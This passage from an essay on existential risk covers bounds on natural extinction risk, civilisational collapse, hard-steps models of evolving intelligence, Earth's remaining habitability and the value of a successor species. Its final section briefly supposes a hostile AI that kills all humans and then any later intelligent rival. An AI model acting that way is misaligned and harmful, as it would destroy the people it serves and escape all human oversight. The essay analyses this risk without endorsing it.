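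The original team defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their mild history. The team ran ten billion simulations to calculate the correct counts. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched them in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was far less accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about mushi's results. FitCoal also recovered a severe crash from simulated data that contained one, and the team now finds no significant difference between African and other populations. But the critics' main complaint was that FitCoal reports crashes that never happened. Showing that it can detect a real one doesn't address that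 complaint, so the crash remains unproven.

### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Whatever happened 900,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* has since survived long enough to put a limit on its natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same formula that gave life's chance of survival, e^(−μt), where μ is now the yearly chance that natural causes end humanity. They then ask how large μ could be before 200,000 years of survival became hard to believe. If the chance of surviving that long was only 1 in 10, then

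e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1,

so μ = ln 10 / 200,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 87,000 per year. Higher rates than this would make humanity's survival a surprise. Rates above 1 in 14,000 would make it a one-in-a-million accident. The table gives both limits for several starting dates.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk if survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Annual risk if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
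|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, cautious date | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. In the first row, the 1-in-10 limit is about 1 in 870 per century. The same calculation for four billion years of life gives a limit of about 1 in 17 million per century for sterilisation. Using the record of life to judge the risk to humans therefore gives a limit about 20,000 times too low.

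The last row needs some care for a similar reason. The genus *Homo* has lasted 2 million years because at least one of its species was always alive, but *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out. Only one human species is left today, so its extinction would also end the genus.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the selection effect might make the record look safer than it was. People can study their own history only after they have developed something like language and science. If that takes a single chance step that could happen at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. In their example, humans typically die out after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to appear. The few populations that developed science in time would have done so very early, so they would look back on about 1,000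 years of history rather than 200,000.

The bias becomes serious only if science can't appear early. In the most extreme case, science always takes exactly 200,000 years to appear, so everyone who asks the question finds a record at least that long and learns nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one in 500 million chance of surviving 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million). They think it would be overconfident to say that an unusually early start to science was even less likely than that. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed.

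They also checked their limits against evidence that the selection effect should distort less. The lifespans of mammal species and other hominin species are consistent with those limits. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every 6 million years, and even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years gives only one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but people have lived through several. Communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba.

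### Why the bound leaves human-made risks open

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined during human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of his odds would still mean a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. This is more than four times the annual risk of 1 in 14,000 that they can rule out almost completely for natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but humanity's 200,000 years of survival do not contradict either.

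The danger posed by natural events can also change as the people facing them change. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that early humans did not depend on modern supply chains when they faced natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government mistaking a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

ÓhÉigeartaigh finds the risk from natural causes extremely low and the risk from human activity far more uncertain. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. He is more concerned about technologies that are new or don't exist yet. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from artificial intelligence that doesn't share human goals and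 one in thirty from engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls such figures partly guesswork, and other researchers have criticised some as too high.

Some of these threats would also weaken the protection that comes from being numerous and widespread. One scenario in the review is an engineered disease that causes no symptoms at first and spreads to most of humanity before anyone notices. Thousands of separate communities could already be infected when the first person fell ill. Remote islands also protect people much less from a person or machine that is deliberately looking for survivors than from a disaster that nobody is directing.

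### Losing civilisation while the species survives

*Homo sapiens* lived without farming for about 96 per cent of its history, so the species doesn't need civilisation to survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The survivors have tens of millions of descendants today, but disease and conquest ended the Aztec and Inca states, and many languages and religions disappeared with the people who knew them.

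A worldwide collapse would be existential only if it were permanent, and there are good reasons to expect at least a partial recovery. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so survivors would probably farm again wherever the climate allowed it. It is harder to say whether they would rebuild industry. The industrial revolution began only once, and it spread so fast that nobody knows how long other societies would have taken to start their own. Survivors would have books and plenty of scrap metal, but much of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone.

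Survivors of a collapse would probably have time to rebuild. If natural causes had a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending humanity each year, a population that took 10,000 years to rebuild would have an 11 per cent chance of dying out first. At 1 in 870,000, the chance would be about 1 per cent. But these limits on the yearly risk are based on people who had wildlife and a bearable climate, which survivors of a collapse might not have. ÓhÉigeartaigh also points out that a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

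## Whether intelligence would evolve again

If a catastrophe killed every human, another species might one day evolve that could build a civilisation. Life's persistence helps the persistence argument most here, because such a species can evolve only if something is still alive. Human extinction might then interrupt intelligence on Earth for a long time rather than end it.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for this, since it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than humans. If a later species achieved everything humanity could have, human extinction would not have been an existential catastrophe in his sense. Toby Ord instead defines the term by the potential of humanity and its descendants. *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a forum post, favours Ord's definition but accepts the strange result that whether an "existential catastrophe" was very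 bad, or bad at all, would depend partly on who came later.

### The value of a possible successor

Harling compared his two disasters, the disease and the asteroid impact, to make this point. The disease doesn't infect other species, while the impact leaves no land vertebrate heavier than 25 kg. For the sake of the example, he supposes that either would finish humanity, and that the disease has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next century and the impact a 0.01 per cent chance. He then supposes a 70 per cent chance that no intelligent species would evolve after the disease, and a 95 per cent chance after the impact. The chances of losing intelligent life for good are

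disease: 1% × 70% = 0.7%

impact: 0.01% × 95% = 0.0095%.

The disease is 100 times as likely to end humanity, but only about 74 times as likely to end intelligent life on Earth. Harling made up the figures to show the method. Even the large gap between 70 and 95 per cent changes the comparison by only about a quarter.

The same reasoning works for any extinction. Let p be the chance that humans die out, r the chance that another technological species then evolves, and v the worth of that species' future as a fraction of ours. If our own future counts as 1, the expected value of the future is (1 − p) + prv, so the expected loss is

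p(1 − rv).

With p = 1 per cent, r = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the loss is 0.85 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if no successor were possible. The table shows how much of the original loss remains for other values.

| | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| r = 0.5 | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| r = 0.9 | 91% | 55% | 19% |

If v can't exceed 1, r and v must both be at least 0.9 to remove nine-tenths of the loss. The formula includes only the value of the long-term future, so it leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which no successor could undo.

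A commenter on Harling's post applied the idea to Ord's estimate of about 16 per cent for total existential risk in the next century. The commenter assumed that a species in our position would evolve every 500 million years or so, and that most of the future's value lies more than 0.8 to 1.2 billion years ahead. These assumptions lowered the estimate to between 9.8 and 12 per cent, which implies an rv of about 0.25 to 0.39. The commenter had spent only a couple of minutes on the model and warned readers not to take the figures or the method at all seriously. One fault was the assumption that none of the catastrophes would make a successor less likely.

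### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point and playing it again. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that the chance of anything like human intelligence then "becomes vanishingly small". Gould's main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals belong to groups that later died out, and he argued that nobody looking at them at the time could have predicted which would survive.

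Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of life. He stressed convergence, the evolution of similar solutions to the same problem in separate lineages. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Parts of intelligence have also evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although their last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm.

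No other lineage is known to have combined these parts into a technological civilisation. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver points out that Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand were each cut off from other land for tens of millions of years. Life evolved more or less separately on each, and none produced a species that made fire.

In a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biologist Ernst Mayr noted that of some 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one developed human-like intelligence. But even if each species had only a 1 in 50 billion chance of doing so, there would be a 63 per cent probability that at least one of another 50 billion species would succeed. Sagan similarly replied that many routes to intelligence could each be very unlikely and still add up to a good chance.

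Biologists can rerun a short stretch of evolution with bacteria. In one long-running *E. coli* experiment, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations. In 2008 Zachary Blount and his colleagues restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. The ability evolved again, but only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, so some earlier mutation had probably made it more likely to evolve.

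The chance that intelligence would evolve again also depends on the starting point. Gould imagined replaying evolution from a time before there were any land animals. After a human extinction, evolution would continue from whatever survived, which might include apes, crows and elephants. Even if Gould is right about the Burgess Shale, the chance of another intelligent species evolving could still be fairly high.

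### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter offered a reason to think that intelligence is rare which doesn't depend on fossils. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's 10 billion years of steady burning. As far as he could see, nothing connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so the two figures might have differed enormously. He considered three possibilities:

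1. Intelligence usually takes much less time to evolve than a star lasts. We should then expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
2. It usually takes about as long as a star lasts. This would be a remarkable coincidence.
3. It usually takes far longer. Most planets then never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before their star fails, often quite late.

Carter chose the third. He proposed that evolution must pass through one or more hard steps, which he later defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time".

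Suppose there are four such steps, each of which takes 100 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 6 billion. Only about one planet in 2 million would complete all four. On those planets, the steps would tend to be evenly spaced, however hard they were, with the last one about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. For n hard steps, the last comes on average after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the time. Rearranging this gives a way to estimate the number of steps:

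n ≈ time taken so far / time remaining.

Carter first assumed that life had about 5 billion years left, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models lowered that figure to about a billion years. If Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago, that gives four or five steps, and Carter raised his own estimate to five or six.

Mills and colleagues find that the steps other researchers list most often are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. If humans alone died out, only the last step would have to happen again. So if the early steps were the hard ones, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be likely to return on Earth.

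If one step remains and it takes β years on average, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − e^(−T/β). The table uses two estimates of how long complex life has left.

| Average wait for the last step | Chance within 1 billion years | Chance within 1.8 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
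| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

Whether intelligence would evolve again depends on how hard the last step, from animals to human intelligence, was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the average waiting times for four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They concluded that these times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

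An example with a single evolutionary step shows why the dates can support such long waits. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years and intelligence appears after 4.4 billion. If the average wait is 1 billion years, intelligence appears early on most planets like Earth, and rarely this late. If the average wait is 1,000 billion years, intelligence appears on hardly any of these planets, but where it does, it is equally likely to appear at any time while the planet is habitable. Among planets where intelligence appears, a date of 4.4 billion years is about 15 times as probable with the longer wait.

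This calculation compares only planets with observers, much as the self-sampling assumption does when many planets share an unknown rate. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to the shorter wait, because about 185 times as many planets would then produce observers. This reverses the odds to about 12 to 1 in favour of the shorter wait. Carter's argument is therefore much less secure than the simple calculation implies.

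The 2021 result also depends on what the researchers assumed before looking at the dates. They gave equal weight to every factor of ten in the waiting time, from minutes (the time a fast bacterium takes to divide) up to some very large limit. The higher the limit, the more weight very long waits start with. To justify long waits for language, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that it might have needed several genetic changes that were useful only in combination. Others think that language evolved gradually, as eyesight did, with each small improvement helping its speakers, in which case the wait could be much shorter.

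### Why humans might have come late anyway

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that they could be wrong if something other than rare chance events explains the long delays. Mills and colleagues offer such an explanation. They argue that Carter treated the Earth as a fixed setting, although it changed greatly and for most of its history could not have supported people.

Their main example is oxygen. They estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live somewhere long-term. Open fires need about 88 per cent, so an industrial civilisation based on burning fuel needs more oxygen than its inhabitants do. The air did not reliably reach these levels until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have appeared only in the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history, so it isn't surprising that they appeared late.

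Carter's supporters also argue that a step that happened only once must be improbable. Mills and colleagues argue that a step might only look unique because other examples died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, plants and algae get their ability to use sunlight from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately taken in a similar bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, biologists would not know about this second case.

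The other reason is that the first species to succeed may prevent others from following. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", and suggest that humans may have done it by driving other intelligent species to extinction. If so, the obstacle would be gone if humans disappeared. But the best-known candidates, such as the Neanderthals, were very close relatives of ours. They may have inherited most of their intelligence from the ancestors we share, so they are weak evidence that intelligence can evolve independently.

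Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. The late rise of oxygen explains why no civilisation arose a billion years ago, but the air has suited people for 400 million years, and only one species is known to have built a civilisation in that time. They note that traces of an earlier industrial civilisation might be absent or hard to recognise, but that isn't evidence that one existed. At face value, one civilisation in 400 million years suggests an average wait of about that length and a 92 per cent chance of another in the next billion years. But anyone who asks the question will find at least one civilisation, however rare civilisations are, so the true average wait could be far longer.

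Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, give another reason not to treat the fast evolution of intelligence as evidence that it was likely. In their model, evolution passes through a series of very unlikely steps, and catastrophes can undo some of them. Where catastrophes are frequent, the vulnerable steps have to happen between one catastrophe and the next. On planets where intelligence evolves, these steps will therefore have happened quickly, even though each was extremely improbable. Humans evolved within 66 million years of the asteroid impact, but the model shows that intelligence could evolve this fast even if it was very unlikely to do so again.

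### What would be left to start from

How many steps evolution would have to repeat depends on what killed the humans. The table shows how long evolution took to get from various stages to *Homo sapiens*. Evolving intelligence again could take less time or more, or might not happen at all.

| Survivors | Time from a similar stage to humans |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and other apes | about 6 to 7 million years since the common ancestor with chimpanzees |
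| Small mammals, but no large land animals | 66 million years |
| Simple animals | over 500 million years |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.6 to 1.9 billion years |
| Only bacteria and similar cells | about 4 billion years |

Carl Shulman thinks that if a disease killed all humans but generally spared other species, chimpanzees would be well placed to develop as humans did. He thinks there is a fairly high chance that intelligence would return. But chimpanzees have had as much time as humans since the two lineages split, and they haven't developed farming or writing. A disease that could kill every human might also infect apes, our closest relatives, which already catch many human diseases.

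The large impact in Harling's example would be worse, since it would kill the apes. If only microbes in deep rock survived, intelligence would be very unlikely to evolve again, because evolution would have to produce complex cells and animals again, and perhaps oxygen-releasing photosynthesis as well. Last time, this took longer than the Earth is likely to remain suitable for complex life.

After a mass extinction, life also takes time to recover. *Circling the drain* gives a typical delay of several million years, which varies by lineage and place. Recovery was faster after the end-Cretaceous extinction than after the end-Permian, according to *The tree balance signature of mass extinction is erased by continued evolution*. An analysis of marine fossils in *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record* suggests that life did not fully recover from the end-Permian until the Early Jurassic,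 which began some 50 million years later. The end-Triassic extinction had done further damage in between. Even a 50-million-year delay would leave time for intelligence to evolve again, but mass extinctions have happened about once every 110 million years on average, so several more might interrupt the next billion years.

When diversity recovers, the lost species do not return. Dolphins have much the same shape as ichthyosaurs, which died out about 90 million years ago, but they are mammals with a very different ancestry. Some groups that survive an extinction never recover. David Jablonski calls such a group a "dead clade walking", because it lingers with few species and may then disappear. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes his finding that the number of survivors in a group is a poor guide to how well it will do later. Some groups recover from very few species, while others with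 many survivors fail to spread. So even if several species of ape survived a catastrophe, their descendants might not flourish.

In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen say that some palaeontologists see mass extinctions as fundamental turning points in evolution, while others see them as temporary interruptions of longer trends. Erwin and Shen find some truth in both views. If intelligence belongs to a long trend towards larger brains, an extinction might only delay it, but if it depended on one lineage of African apes, the delay could easily become permanent.

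### How long the Earth will stay habitable

A successor has to evolve before the brightening Sun makes the Earth unsuitable for complex life. The weathering of rock helps keep the planet cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air, but it may eventually leave too little for plants to grow.

Researchers have several times revised their estimates of how long plants will survive. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants would survive only another 100 million years, assuming they would die once carbon dioxide fell below 150 parts per million, about a third of today's level. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting extended this to 900 million years, pointing out that some plants, including maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on about 10 parts per million.

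*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) extended the limit again. Recent evidence suggests that weathering speeds up less with warmth than researchers had thought. If so, carbon dioxide would fall more slowly, and could even rise for a time as plants died and stopped helping to break down rock. Plants would then last for about 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and die of heat instead of a lack of carbon dioxide. With the longest lifetime, Carter's formula gives only 2.4 hard steps. This suggests that intelligence may evolve more easily than his later estimates implied, although there is no limit to how improbable even one step can be.

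*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model, which predicts less warming than the simpler models as the Sun brightens. It compares two extremes, one in which weathering holds the temperature steady while carbon dioxide falls, and one in which carbon dioxide stays the same while the planet warms.

| Estimate | Time left for plants | What kills them |
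|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 billion years | too little carbon dioxide |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 billion years | too little carbon dioxide |
| Graham and colleagues, weak effect of warmth on weathering | 1.6–1.86 billion years | heat |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, steady temperature | 1.35–1.84 billion years | too little carbon dioxide |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, steady carbon dioxide | 1.68–1.87 billion years | heat |

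The longest estimates apply only to the hardiest plants. One of Graham and colleagues' simulations has an average surface temperature of about 54 °C after 1.6 billion years, which would kill any large animal that lived like a mammal. In the cooler case, there would be so little carbon dioxide that plants would grow very slowly, leaving little for animals to eat.

Oxygen might also run out first. In 2021 Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated that the air will hold more than 1 per cent of its present oxygen for about another 1.1 billion years. People need over half the present amount, so creatures like us would have somewhat less time. But Ozaki and Reinhard assumed that weathering responds strongly to warmth, and if plants last longer than they expected, oxygen might too. A successor probably has several hundred million years, and perhaps more than a billion. That is ample time if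 small mammals survive and the last step isn't hard, but much too little for evolution to start again from bacteria.

### What a successor's future would be worth

Even if a successor were certain to evolve, v could be small. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, a species with different values might create little of what we care about. One commenter on Harling's post, though, thinks that a civilisation descended from cats would still love its young. Any social animal would probably have to cooperate to build a civilisation, but it might sympathise with fewer or more creatures than humans do. If it caused enough suffering, v would be negative and the loss from human extinction would be greater than p.

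People who believe there are moral truths any intelligent being could discover have a reason to put v nearer to 1, and those who think values depend on a species' particular history have a reason to put it lower.

How risks compare under the formula depends on v, although Harling suggested that v can be left out because it is probably the same whatever kills us. The less a successor's future is worth, the less it matters whether one can evolve. Harling's example assumed that v is 1, which made the disease about 74 times as important as the impact. If v is 0.1, the ratio is about 97, close to the original 100.

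A successor would also have to survive its own inventions. If humans destroyed themselves with technology, that would be some evidence that technological species tend to do so. v should therefore be lower after such an extinction than after an asteroid impact.

Another commenter proposed leaving information about humanity on the Moon for the next civilisation to find. That civilisation might learn of dangers from it, and might even use records of our DNA to bring humans back. Harling doubted that reviving humans would recover much of what humanity had lost, because the new humans would probably be few and under the control of a more advanced species.

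### If artificial intelligence is the cause

Harling assumes that a hostile artificial intelligence able to kill every human would also kill any equally intelligent species that evolved later. In that case, r is close to zero even if most animals survive. An AI that ran for millions of years would have plenty of time to notice a possible rival, and might have covered the land with machinery long before one appeared. The assumption is weaker if the machines needed human engineers and soon broke down, because a species that evolved ten million years later might then find only odd traces in the rock.

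Ord's one in six includes a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI. If Harling is right, no successor could reduce this part, so the total could never fall below about 10 per cent, which rules out the lower end of the commenter's range, 9.8 per cent. Even if all the remaining risk came from human extinction, an rv of 0.15 would reduce Ord's total only from 16.7 to about 15.7 per cent.

An AI that killed everyone while pursuing some goal of its own might itself count as a successor, if it were conscious and its future were worth having. But it might not be conscious, and even if it were, its future might be worth little.

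Evidence that intelligence evolves easily could also make AI more worrying. If natural selection can readily produce intelligent minds without planning, engineers may find it easier to build one. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found that observation selection effects complicate this inference, because we would see that intelligence had evolved here however unlikely that was. If the inference holds, the evidence that raises r for diseases and asteroids also raises p for AI, and r for AI may be close to zero.
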